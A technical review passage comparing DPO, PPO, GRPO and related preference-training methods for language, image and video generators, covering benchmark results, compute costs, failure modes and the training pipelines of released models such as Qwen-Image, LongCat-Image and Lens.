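A test with a known reward gave clearer evidence. The models continued film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the text was. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

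The main objection to these comparisons is that DPO's developers chose and ran the PPO baselines. They tuned PPO for the film reviews and barely tuned DPO's beta for the summaries. But for the dialogue test they used a PPO model trained by someone else, and they found no prompt or sampling temperature with which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a language model with no preference training. That result may reflect one poor model rather than PPO in general. The experiments also predate GRPO.

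### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared the methods within a single program, using one family of language models and the same school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
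| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

GRPO scored slightly below DPO on the smallest model and almost nine points above it on the next size up. Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models, so it is unclear from this study whether the lead lasts. The reversal at 7 billion parameters involves only offline methods.

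Part of that reversal comes from formatting, because the strict scoring rule rejects correct answers in the wrong format. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model solved 10.7% of the problems under the strict rule and 62.9% under a more lenient one. At 7 billion, DPO ranks first under the lenient rule at 85.0%, while SimPO falls behind at 81.0%, barely ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 80.3%.

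Li also tested 19 variants of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none was significantly better than the original. The best averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for plain DPO. With only five runs of each and so many comparisons, even this four-point gap was not statistically significant, so the study could have missed smaller real gains. On a set of competition problems, five of the main methods, including GRPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another.

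Rankings of image-training methods can also depend on the generator. Fine-tuning on only the preferred images worked about as well as an improved form of DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but made the larger SDXL worse. Developers should therefore be cautious about using results from an old generator to choose a method for a new one.

### DPO and GRPO on the same image generator

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, the same reward models, four images per prompt and a similar amount of computing time. For DPO, the team generated all the images in advance and paired the highest-scoring image for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. GRPO generated new images throughout training.

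The prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark with detailed descriptions of several objects, their attributes and their relationships. The team used it to measure performance on familiar kinds of prompt, and used GenEval's short, formulaic prompts to measure how well the training carried over to unfamiliar ones.

| Source of the reward | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | T2I-CompBench: DPO | GenEval: GRPO | GenEval: DPO |
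|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language model | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

DPO outscored GRPO by 3.4 to 7.8 points on the familiar prompts with all four rewards, but GRPO scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher on GenEval. With two of the rewards, the generator scored slightly lower on GenEval after DPO than before training.

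Scores for some GenEval skills changed more than the totals did. With HPS as the reward, DPO raised the score for giving two objects the right colours from 63.5 to 70.3, but lowered counting from 54.4 to 48.1 and position from 76.3 to 67.3. GRPO raised counting to 60.6 and position to 78.8, and left the colour score almost unchanged.

The team then repeated the experiment with HPS and more images, more prompts or more rounds of training:

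| Setting | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | T2I-CompBench: DPO | GenEval: GRPO | GenEval: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, four images per prompt | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| Eight images per prompt | 51.06 | 55.17 | 80.29 | 79.24 |
| Sixteen images per prompt | 51.99 | 52.85 | 78.50 | 75.30 |
| Three times as many prompts | 51.11 | 54.30 | 78.21 | 79.25 |
| Third repeated round | 51.45 | 55.28 | 78.21 | 77.45 |

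The figure of 79.24 is the average of the six published category scores, because the printed total appears to be a misprint.

Going from four to eight images helped DPO on both tests, but sixteen made it worse on both. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to bias from excessive sampling. The highest score among many images may be more likely to be one of the reward model's mistakes. Repeated rounds helped DPO most on the familiar prompts, while its GenEval score peaked at 78.16 in the second repeat.

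GRPO led on GenEval until the team tripled the number of prompts, after which DPO scored about a point higher. A wider range of prompts may therefore reduce DPO's problem with unfamiliar ones. The tables give one figure for each setting and no variation between runs, so differences of about a point are uncertain. GRPO also used smaller groups here than in Flow-GRPO, which used 24 images per prompt.

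### DPO baselines in the GRPO papers

The two papers that brought GRPO to flow-matching models both report that it beats DPO. In *Flow-GRPO*, every method received the same number of images per prompt at each step, and only the update rule differed. DPO trained on the best and worst image in each group and discarded the rest. With PickScore as the reward, GRPO finished well ahead and online DPO came second. The team tried several values of beta for online DPO, so the baseline had some tuning. However, the experiment did not match the computation in each update, and it used PickScore to evaluate preference training as well as to supply the reward.

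Xue and colleagues compared five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in their DanceGRPO experiments. These are the HPSv2.1 scores after training on that reward:

| Version | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.239 |
| Online DPO | 0.241 |
| DDPO | 0.297 |
| ReFL | 0.357 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 |

ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient, came close to GRPO, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer GRPO when the reward is differentiable. The DPO result is surprisingly weak. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained the similar Stable Diffusion 1.5 with online DPO, and the trained model's images beat the original's in 60% to 83% of comparisons, depending on which of five automatic measures was used. Win rates can be high even when the average gain is small, so the two results may be compatible. But Xue and colleagues do not report searching for good DPO settings or giving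 each method the same amount of computing, and their DPO baseline may have been poorly tuned.

| Study | Who ran the comparison | What it matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO's developers | Preference data, although PPO also used extra prompts | DPO ahead of PPO |
| Li | An outside researcher | Models, problems and software, but not computing time | DPO slightly ahead at 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO ahead at 1.5 billion |
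| Tong and colleagues | An outside team | Prompts, rewards, images per prompt and approximate computing time | DPO ahead on familiar prompts, GRPO usually ahead on others |
| *Flow-GRPO* | Flow-GRPO's developers | Images per prompt | GRPO ahead |
| Xue and colleagues | DanceGRPO's developers | Starting model and reward | GRPO ahead |

In all three papers by a method's developers, that method performed best. The two outside studies gave mixed results, and neither used a diffusion or flow-matching model. DPO needs several approximations for those models, so its good results on Janus-Pro may not carry over to them.

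### How much fresh samples contribute

Training on newly generated images instead of stored ones can improve DPO without changing its loss. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, online DPO won 74.9% of comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over the five measures, and offline DPO won 65.1%. Supervised fine-tuning, however, worked better on the stored winning images from Pick-a-Pic, because images generated quickly during training were of lower quality.

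The benefit of online DPO may appear only with enough scored samples. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) tested online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures. With 100 scored structures, they did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average accuracy of 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. These figures come from one protein, so they show only that more scored structures can help online DPO without helping offline DPO.

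The choice between two online methods can also depend on how long training lasts. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) compared online DPO with GRPO for training flow models that work on discrete tokens, using PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty. DPO's score rose faster at first but fell steadily after 700 updates, which made GRPO the better choice for longer training. A KL penalty might have changed this result.

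### Counting the computation

One DPO pair at one noise level needs four forward passes, because each of the two images goes through both the model being trained and the reference model. Only the two passes through the model being trained need gradients. GRPO has to generate its images first, so a group of 24 images with 10 denoising steps each takes $24\times10=240$ forward passes before any update.

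The table compares the compute needed for one prompt, assuming that GRPO trains on all ten steps, the sampler does not use classifier-free guidance, and calculating gradients takes twice as much compute as a forward pass.

| | Offline DPO, stored pair | Online DPO, group of 24 | GRPO, group of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to generate images | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Passes in the update, with gradients | 2 | 2 | 240 |
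| Passes in the update, without gradients | 2 | 2 | 240 for the KL penalty |
| Total, in units of one forward pass | 8 | 248 | 1,200 |

The pass through the trained model counts as three units when it includes gradients. Leaving out the KL penalty would reduce GRPO's total to 960.

A whole Flow-GRPO update takes about 3.5 times as much compute as an offline DPO update, although one group takes 150 times as much as one pair. A single pair gives a very noisy signal, so published Diffusion-DPO runs often average over 2,048 pairs per update, which comes to 16,384 units. Flow-GRPO's round of 1,152 images contains 48 groups and comes to 57,600 units under the same assumptions. The DPO total excludes the work of making the pairs, which would narrow the gap further.

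If a developer generates eight images per prompt with 40 steps each and keeps one pair, that pair takes 320 passes to make. If training uses it five times, generation adds 64 passes to the 8 units of each use. Janus-Pro generates images token by token, so this count does not apply to it directly, but Tong and colleagues' timings show the same pattern:

| Reward model | Generating images for DPO | Scoring them | DPO training | DPO total | GRPO total |
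|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 1.51 hours | 0.83 | 0.67 | 2.99 | 2.92 |
| ImageReward | 1.50 hours | 0.08 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| UnifiedReward | 1.51 hours | 1.80 | 0.67 | 3.97 | 4.03 |

A single DPO run takes about as long as a GRPO run when the developer has to make the preference pairs. Reusing the pairs saves time because only the training has to be repeated. With HPS, trying five DPO settings on the same pairs would take about 5.7 hours, compared with 14.6 hours for five full GRPO runs. Public pairs need no generation or scoring, but they come from other models.

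At $0.05 per human judgement, the price used in the budget for 10,000 prompts, judging 5,600 pairs once each costs $280. GRPO needs a program or a reward model to score the new images it generates. At the same price, the 136,892 comparisons used to train ImageReward, a public reward model, would cost about $6,800. Developers can avoid this expense by using the public model, but they may have to pay it if they need a reward model for new preferences.

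Memory use also depends on the setup. Offline DPO needs the trained model and a reference model. Online DPO also needs a reward model but, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, no value network. GRPO also avoids the value network that PPO needs, and it needs a reference model only if it uses a KL penalty. With LoRA, neither DPO nor GRPO needs a second full copy of the model being trained.

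Xue and colleagues found that some generators needed guidance during GRPO training to produce usable images, and that stable training then required optimising the predictions both with and without the prompt, which roughly doubled memory use. They used 8 H800 GPUs for Stable Diffusion and 32 for flow-matching image models, though these are not minimum requirements.

### Cost per improvement

The number of passes per update doesn't show which method needs less compute for a given improvement, because the number of updates varies so much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *OP-GRPO* that Flow-GRPO often takes thousands of GPU hours, partly because it discards good images after each round. Their method saves the best image from a group, along with its denoising path, and can reuse it as one of the 24 images when the same prompt comes up again.

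OP-GRPO generates nearly as many images per round as Flow-GRPO, but it needs far fewer rounds of training. After 1,020 updates on GenEval, OP-GRPO scored 0.88 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Their best scores were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95. On average across the tasks, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final result with 34.2% of the updates.

Counting updates can also understate how much computation training needs. Xue and colleagues generated pools of 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt and trained on only the eight best and eight worst. Larger pools made the reward rise in fewer updates, but a pool of 256 takes sixteen times as much sampling as a pool of 16. Xue and colleagues left the technique optional.

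The choice of method also depends on how large an improvement the developer needs. On the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, Li's DPO run gained 17.9 points in 0.33 GPU hours, while GRPO gained 26.8 points in 2.8 hours. DPO used about a fifth as much GPU time per point, not counting the time needed to generate the preference pairs. For a developer who needs the higher score, this efficiency helps only if further DPO training can close the gap.

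A useful cost comparison records the GPU hours each method needs to reach the same target on a measure that neither method trained on. Those hours should include all generation and scoring, as well as failed runs and the search for settings, since the successful run may account for only a small part of the total.

### How each method fails

DPO can look more stable than it is to a developer who watches only the loss, because offline DPO can keep lowering its loss while the generator gets worse at denoising the preferred images. Reinforcement learning can fail in more ways, but many of those failures show up immediately in the reward.

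| Method | Possible failure | What the main training curve shows | What helps to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Denoising errors rise on winners and losers | A falling loss | Separate error curves and sample images |
| Online DPO | Collapse when beta is too small, or decline in a long run | A falling reward | The reward curve |
| DDPO on flow-matching models | Divergence | A falling or erratic reward | The reward curve |
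| GRPO with a learned reward | Unnatural or nearly identical images | A rising reward | A second scorer, human judges and several images per prompt |
| GRPO on prompts that are too hard | Every image gets the same low score, so nothing changes | A flat reward | The share of groups with equal scores |

Xue and colleagues found that DDPO always diverged on flow-matching models, while their own GRPO-based method trained successfully. Both methods used a sampler with added randomness. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the divergence. Training also diverged when Zhang and colleagues reused old images without correcting for changes in the generator. Even with the correction, they had to regenerate the last denoising steps, where the probability ratios become extremely unreliable.

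Small changes to an online algorithm can greatly affect its results. Li tried three versions of GRPO on the smallest language model, which started at 19.6%. One reached 32.5%, another 19.9%, and the third fell to 0.15%. Most DPO variants had much closer scores, although SimPO, an offline method, also left a larger model worse than it started. These results support the claim that DPO is easier to set up, at least for a team that starts with established settings.

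These runs do not show that DPO gives more repeatable results than GRPO. Over three runs of each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores had a standard deviation of 0.61 points for DPO and 0.57 for GRPO. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li's earlier offline runs had looked perfectly repeatable only because a software error fed them the data in the same order regardless of the random seed.

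The most serious failure of online training is reward hacking, which often cannot be detected from the reward used in training. In their survey of GRPO, Liu and colleagues describe visual generators as particularly susceptible to it. Offline DPO can inherit a reward model's biases through its labels, but it does not keep generating new images that exploit them.

### What a separate reward model offers

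A separate reward model lets developers examine the preference signal before they change the generator. They can measure how often it agrees with people on held-out pairs, check whether it favours certain faces or styles, and test it on images with known defects. They can also replace it, or combine it with another reward, without relabelling a dataset.

Tong and colleagues used a simple test of this kind. They generated four images for each GenEval prompt and used a reward model to select one. The selected images scored 82.14 with HPS, 82.41 with ImageReward and 84.49 with UnifiedReward. Training with either GRPO or DPO produced the same ranking of the three reward models. Three models are too few to establish a rule, particularly when two are only 0.27 points apart, but the test takes little compute compared with a training run.

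Choosing among four images also beat both trained models with each of these rewards. But it makes every image four times as expensive for users, so training becomes more attractive as usage grows. Developers can use the same reward model to choose images and to train the generator, as well as to filter data, label DPO pairs and compare saved versions of the generator.

DPO's implicit reward is less convenient than a separate reward model, because calculating it takes two models and several noise draws, and it can predict preferences poorly even when the generator has improved. The original human preference pairs are easy to inspect, however, and preserve disagreements that a single score hides. A reward model is worth the extra resources when developers expect to reuse it and have checked it against human judgements. Otherwise it adds another source of error.

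### A decision table

The methods below are starting points. A short trial on the actual generator is more informative than a ranking of methods tested on a different one, provided that the developer judges the results with a measure that wasn't used as the reward. "Sampling" means the compute needed to generate enough new outputs during training.

| Reward or labels | Data | Sampling | Training budget | Method to try first |
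|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices, no reliable scorer | Pairs similar to the generator's own output | Expensive or cheap | Small | Offline DPO, with fine-tuning on the winners as a comparison |
| Likes and dislikes for single images | No pairs | Expensive or cheap | Small | Diffusion-KTO |
| Reward model that agrees well with people | Varied prompts | Expensive | Small or medium | Offline DPO on the best and worst of about eight images per prompt |
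| Reward model that agrees well with people | Varied prompts | Cheap | Medium | Online DPO, stopping when an independent score falls |
| Reward model that agrees well with people | Large, varied set of prompts | Cheap | Large | GRPO with a KL penalty and a second reward |
| Differentiable reward model | Varied prompts | Cheap, with enough memory for gradients | Medium | ReFL or AlignProp |
| Automatic check of a clear requirement | Prompts on which the generator sometimes succeeds | Cheap | Large | GRPO, or a faster relative such as DiffusionNFT |
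| Automatic check of a clear requirement | Prompts on which the generator sometimes succeeds | Expensive | Small | Choosing the best of several images, or GDRO on a stored set |
| Any reward | Prompts on which the generator almost never succeeds | Expensive or cheap | Medium | Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples, followed by one of the methods above |

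## What released image generators use

Developers' technical reports show which methods companies used in released models. In an early case, Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO in 2024 to the base models of Stable Diffusion 3, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to Karthik and colleagues, the medium-sized version used 3 million human preferences. GRPO for flow-matching models appeared in 2025, and several of the teams that adopted it that year added it after a DPO stage.

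### DPO first, online training second

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter image generator, in August 2025. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the team followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO on a relatively large scale, then used GRPO for small, fine-grained refinements. The team chose DPO for the larger stage because it needs less computation and learns from stored preferences, which makes it easier to scale.

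In December, Meituan's team gave almost the same reasons for LongCat-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* also describes DPO as a way to correct common structural faults and so reduce the share of bad images. The online stage used reward models for distortion, human preference and the accuracy of written text. A fourth reward model detected AI-generated images, so the generator received a higher reward when its images passed for photographs.

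The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), on a Tencent model from September 2025, describes a similar division of work. Tencent's team ran DPO in two stages to reduce distorted structures, unstable sampling and visible artefacts. It used MixGRPO, a variant of GRPO, to improve realism, beauty and the match with the prompt. It also refined realism and clarity with SRPO, an online method guided by gradients, and its own reward distribution alignment (ReDA), which pulls the generator towards a set of high-reward outputs.

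A separate team at Alibaba built Ovis-Image, released in November 2025, mainly to render text well with only 7 billion parameters. The team first trained it with DPO on everyday scenes and design work, then ran GRPO for about 500 steps on a small set of prompts for posters, title cards, product labels and other images with Chinese or English text. During GRPO, a KL penalty kept the model close to the DPO-trained version it started from.

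DPO runs described as "large-scale" were sometimes small by academic standards. Meituan's recipe lists 4,000 DPO updates with a batch size of 64 and 300 GRPO updates with a batch size of 32. If the DPO batch size refers to pairs, the run processed 256,000 of them, a sixteenth of the number in a typical academic run of 2,000 updates with 2,048 pairs each. The DPO stage may also have used less compute than the GRPO stage. Counted in forward passes, as in the earlier comparison, DPO took about 2.0 million units. GRPO, with 12 denoising steps per image, took about 0.46 million if its batch size refers to images. If it refers to prompts, GRPO would have used more compute than DPO with as few as five images per prompt.

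### Where the pairs came from

| Model | Candidates | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Several images from the model, sometimes with a reference image | Annotators, who chose the best and worst |
| Ovis-Image | One image from a filtered collection and one from the supervised model | Several scoring models |
| LongCat-Image | Six images from the model | Annotators, who gave marks from 1 to 5 |

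Alibaba's Ovis team relied most heavily on automatic scores. It first used HPSv3, CLIP, PickScore and similar measures to select attractive images that matched their prompts. These made up about 90% of the collection, and the rest came from in-house posters, illustrations and other design work. The supervised model then generated a second image for each prompt, and scoring models determined which image won. The selected images had already passed a filter based on such scores, so they probably won most of the comparisons. If so, DPO mainly shifted the model's output towards the collection's style. The team also mentions human preference data but does not describe how it collected them.

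Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image learned mostly from their own outputs, which avoids differences in style between two generators. The drawback is that human annotators have to judge several images for every prompt.

### MPO, an online method without groups

GRPO cannot compute an advantage until every image in a group has a score. Meituan's team developed monolithic policy optimisation (MPO) to remove that wait. MPO generates a single image for a prompt and updates the generator straight away. With no group to supply an average, the program keeps an estimate of the score that each prompt $c$ usually earns, with mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. When a new image scores $r$, the mean moves part of the way towards it:

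$$\mu_c \leftarrow \mu_c + K\,(r-\mu_c),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}^2$ is the expected noise in a single score.

Suppose the expected score for the prompt about the red bicycle is 0.60 and both variances are 0.04, so $K$ is 0.5. A new image that scores 0.80 has a raw advantage of 0.20. It moves the expected score to 0.70 and halves its variance to 0.02. If the generator has changed a lot since the last update, the program adds some variance back, because old scores are a poorer guide to new images.

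The program rescales the advantage using running statistics from all prompts and calls the result $\tilde A$. It then applies the ordinary flow-matching loss to the generated image, with a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w_c\,\tilde A\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2\big],\qquad w_c=1+\gamma\,\frac{|r-\mu_c|}{\sigma_c}.$$

The factor $w_c$ gives surprising scores more influence. In the example, $w_c$ is 1.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, the team's setting. The program also chooses a prompt more often if its expected score is uncertain or if it has rarely come up.

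MPO's running estimate resembles the average that DDPO kept for each prompt, and both are useful only if prompts recur. For a below-average image, $\tilde A$ is negative, so MPO's loss keeps falling as the generator gets worse at denoising that image, a weakness it shares with Diffusion-DPO. The formula in the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* has no clipping or KL penalty to limit this. Meituan's team calls MPO more efficient and stable than GRPO but publishes no measured comparison. The report's main training recipe lists only GRPO, so the released model may not have been trained with MPO.

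### What the combined pipelines gained

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives GenEval scores for the model before and after preference training. The overall score rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The position score rose most, from 0.76 to 0.87, followed by the score for giving two objects the right attributes, from 0.77 to 0.83. The other four skills gained between 0.01 and 0.04. These figures cover DPO and GRPO together, so most of the gain could have come from either stage. The team does not name the reward model it used for GRPO.

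Alibaba's text-rendering results for Ovis-Image cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much each training stage contributed. The model spelled 92% of words correctly on CVTG-2K, a test with two to five pieces of English text per image, compared with 83% for the much larger Qwen-Image and 86% for GPT-4o. GRPO trained this skill directly, but so did parts of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The clearest evidence about a single stage is still that DPO often produced noisy images without the Diffusion-SDPO safeguard.

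Meituan's team reports that DPO greatly reduced the rate of bad images from LongCat-Image, but does not give the rate. The finished model scored 0.87 on GenEval, the same as Qwen-Image before its preference training. In the same comparison, HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 0.72, although it was trained with DPO and three further methods. The models differ in size, data and architecture, so the number of training stages is a poor predictor of a model's score.

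Meituan also released LongCat-Image-Edit, a model that edits existing pictures according to instructions. Its preference training consisted of DPO alone. The team started from a checkpoint of the image generator from before supervised fine-tuning, because heavily tuned models had proved harder to teach new editing tasks. For the DPO stage, the editing model produced five candidates per instruction, and professional annotators picked the most successful edit as the winner and the failed ones as losers. The training program skipped pairs with abnormally large gradients, which often indicate bad data.

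The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* says that LongCat-Image-Edit scored 4.50 out of 5 on ImgEdit, an automatic editing test, compared with 4.35 for Google's Nano Banana. People who compared edits side by side preferred Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 to LongCat-Image-Edit, but they preferred LongCat-Image-Edit to FLUX.1 Kontext Pro and an updated version of Qwen-Image's editing model. DPO alone was therefore still enough for a competitive open model in late 2025, at least for editing.

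### Qwen-Image-2.0 without DPO

In May 2026, nine months after Qwen-Image, the same team published the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, which describes training that goes directly from supervised fine-tuning to reward models and GRPO. Xu and colleagues give the details in their June report on the resulting model, Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. Neither report describes a DPO stage or explains why the team stopped using one.

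The June pipeline uses several reward models, most of them fine-tuned from Qwen's vision-language models. One checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and another rates light, composition and texture. A third, for portraits, rates faces, skin and hair and checks for faults such as the wrong number of fingers. A fourth, for editing, checks whether the edit follows the instruction. The vision-language models could not reliably detect subtle changes to a face, so the team added a separate scorer that checks whether the person still looks the same.

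Each vision-language reward model gives a mark from 1 to 5. This is pointwise scoring, in which the model learns from marks for single images instead of from pairs. The reward is the average mark, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigns to each mark $s$:

$$R(x,c)=\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s\mid x,c).$$

If the reward model assigns a probability of 10% to a mark of 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the reward $R$ is 4.2. Training minimises the squared difference between $R$ and the annotator's mark.

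Xu and colleagues chose this approach because it led to better images than a reward model trained on pairs. However, their evidence is a set of example pictures, and the two groups of annotators followed different rules. Those giving marks rated quality and fidelity separately, while those comparing pairs put the match with the prompt first, then distortions, then texture. This difference may explain part of the result. If absolute marks do carry more useful information, that favours reward models over DPO, whose loss uses only which image won. Meituan also collected marks from 1 to 5, but converted them to winners and losers before training.

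### Guidance and reward hacking

Xu and colleagues tested three ways of combining classifier-free guidance with reinforcement learning:

| Guidance when generating images | Guidance in the training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training became unstable and the images collapsed into incoherent pictures |
| No | No | Rewards rose, but the model lost artistic styles and forgot what well-known people look like |
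| Yes | No | Training stayed stable and the model kept its earlier knowledge |

They chose the third option. The reward models then score images of the quality that users would get. The update changes only the prediction made with the prompt, which also saves computation. By contrast, DiffusionNFT leaves guidance out, and DanceGRPO uses it in both places for some generators. The best choice may depend on how much a generator relies on guidance before training begins.

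The team generated its training images in 40 steps with a deterministic sampler, which suggests an update closer to DiffusionNFT than to Flow-GRPO. Training on all 40 noise levels led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so the team trained on a subset. It used mainly high noise levels, where the generator forms the layout and is less able to exploit the reward through fine texture.

The team also used the base model to generate a group of images for each prompt, and kept only the prompts with a large enough gap between the highest and lowest reward. This removed many of the groups in which GRPO would have turned tiny reward differences into large advantages. The team gave more weight to the portrait reward for portraits and to accuracy for prompts with written text, which helped prevent all images from drifting towards one style.

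### Merging two specialised models

A model trained with rewards for generation may become worse at editing, and the reverse. Xu and colleagues therefore trained two specialists and merged them by on-policy distillation. A student model, which starts as a copy of the base model, generates an image step by step. At every step, the specialist for that task predicts the velocity from the same noisy image, and the student learns to match it:

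$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n}\|v_{\mathrm{student}}(x_{t_n})-v_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x_{t_n})\|^2\Big].$$

Because the noisy images come from the student's own attempts, the student learns to correct the errors it makes. This stage uses no reward model. The teachers use guidance and the student does not, so the student also learns to reproduce the effect of guidance with one prediction per step instead of two.

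Training one model on both tasks with all the rewards at once also improved on the base model, but the merged version produced sharper details and kept faces more recognisable in edited pictures. The team again shows examples rather than measurements.

### What Qwen-Image-2.0-RL gained

Xu and colleagues tested the finished model on Qwen-Image-Bench, where a judging model trained on ratings from 80 professional artists scores images from 0 to 100.

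| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

The arena votes are stronger evidence, because people compared the images without knowing which model had made them. The Elo rating for generation rose by 78 points overall and improved in all eight categories, with the largest gain, 93 points, in 3D modelling. The rating for editing also rose by 93 points, from 1256 to 1349. On the usual Elo scale, a 93-point lead corresponds to winning about 63% of votes.

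These gains come from the whole pipeline, including the distillation. They show that reinforcement learning with learned rewards can improve a strong commercial generator without DPO. But the team did not train a DPO version of Qwen-Image-2.0, so the results do not show whether DPO would have done worse, or whether a DPO stage before reinforcement learning would have helped.

Qwen's team also uses GRPO to train the language model that expands users' short prompts into detailed ones. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, this 9-billion-parameter model writes several versions of a prompt, a frozen image generator draws them, and the rewards depend partly on the resulting pictures. The team also sorts failures by cause. It adds data when the generator lacks knowledge, improves the prompt rewriting when the request was unclear, and adjusts the rewards when preference training is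 at fault. With offline DPO, fixing a fault in preference training would usually require new preference pairs.

### Online training straight after pretraining

*Lens* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a generator with 3.8 billion parameters that skips even more stages, going directly from pretraining to DiffusionNFT. DiffusionNFT training lasted 180 updates on 64 GPUs, and each update used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt. That comes to about 207,000 images and little more than one pass through the 8,406 prompts.

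For every prompt, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote ten specific criteria, and the team added a general one about coherent structure and plausible physics. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, scored the images against this list. Because no people compared images for this reward, the method is online reinforcement learning but not RLHF in the narrow sense.

Narrowing the range of training prompts lowered the model's scores. It scored 0.930 on GenEval when trained on all the prompts and 0.916 when trained on a quarter of them. Removing prompts about written text lowered its CVTG-2K score from 0.869 to 0.832. These tests compare versions of reinforcement learning, so they do not show how the model would have performed with DPO.

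### Methods by date

| Date | Model | Developer | Preference training, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stability AI | DPO |
| August 2025 | Qwen-Image | Alibaba | DPO, then a smaller GRPO stage |
| September 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | DPO in two stages, MixGRPO, then SRPO and ReDA |
| November 2025 | Ovis-Image | Alibaba | DPO, then GRPO on text rendering |
| December 2025 | LongCat-Image | Meituan | DPO, then GRPO or MPO |
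| December 2025 | LongCat-Image-Edit | Meituan | DPO |
| May 2026 | Lens | Microsoft | DiffusionNFT with a language model as judge |
| June 2026 | Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | Alibaba | Reward models and GRPO, then distillation |

JoyAI-Image (May 2026) also uses reward models and a variant of GRPO. The dates suggest a move from DPO alone to DPO followed by online training, then to online training alone. But only a few models show the last step, and the same company produced two of the 2025 pipelines and the most detailed one from 2026.

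The list is incomplete because developers of closed models disclose little about their training. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* names DPO, GRPO and learned reward models together as current practice, but the heading of its section on closed models includes the words "A Speculative Reading". The list therefore leaves out some of the best generators. In the Qwen-Image-Bench results that Xu and colleagues published, the four models that scored higher than Qwen-Image-2.0-RL are all closed models from OpenAI and Google.

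## Video generation

Most video generators use the same diffusion and flow-matching methods as image generators, but each sample takes far more computation because a five-second clip contains dozens of frames. The frames must also be consistent with each other. In a clip of a man cycling past a blue door, the bicycle must keep its shape and the door must stay in place while the wheels turn. One clip might show a flawless bicycle that hardly moves, while another shows plenty of movement but a wheel that bends halfway through. A preference pair made of these two clips has only one label, which doesn't separate the quality of the motion from the consistency of the bicycle's shape.

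### The cost of generating and judging videos

CogVideoX, an open video model, takes 550 seconds to generate one 720p clip on an H100 GPU, according to Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*. At that speed, the 1,152 samples in one round of Flow-GRPO would take 176 GPU hours if they were videos instead of images. Offline DPO reuses stored clips, so it doesn't have to generate new ones each round.

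Methods that use the reward's gradient run out of memory because the gradient has to pass through the decoder that turns the model's compressed representation into frames. In *OnlineVPO* (2024), Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that ReFL, one such method, could handle at most 68 frames at 240p, or 17 frames at 360p, on an A100 GPU. Their DPO training handled 68 frames at 720p and left a quarter of the GPU's memory free.

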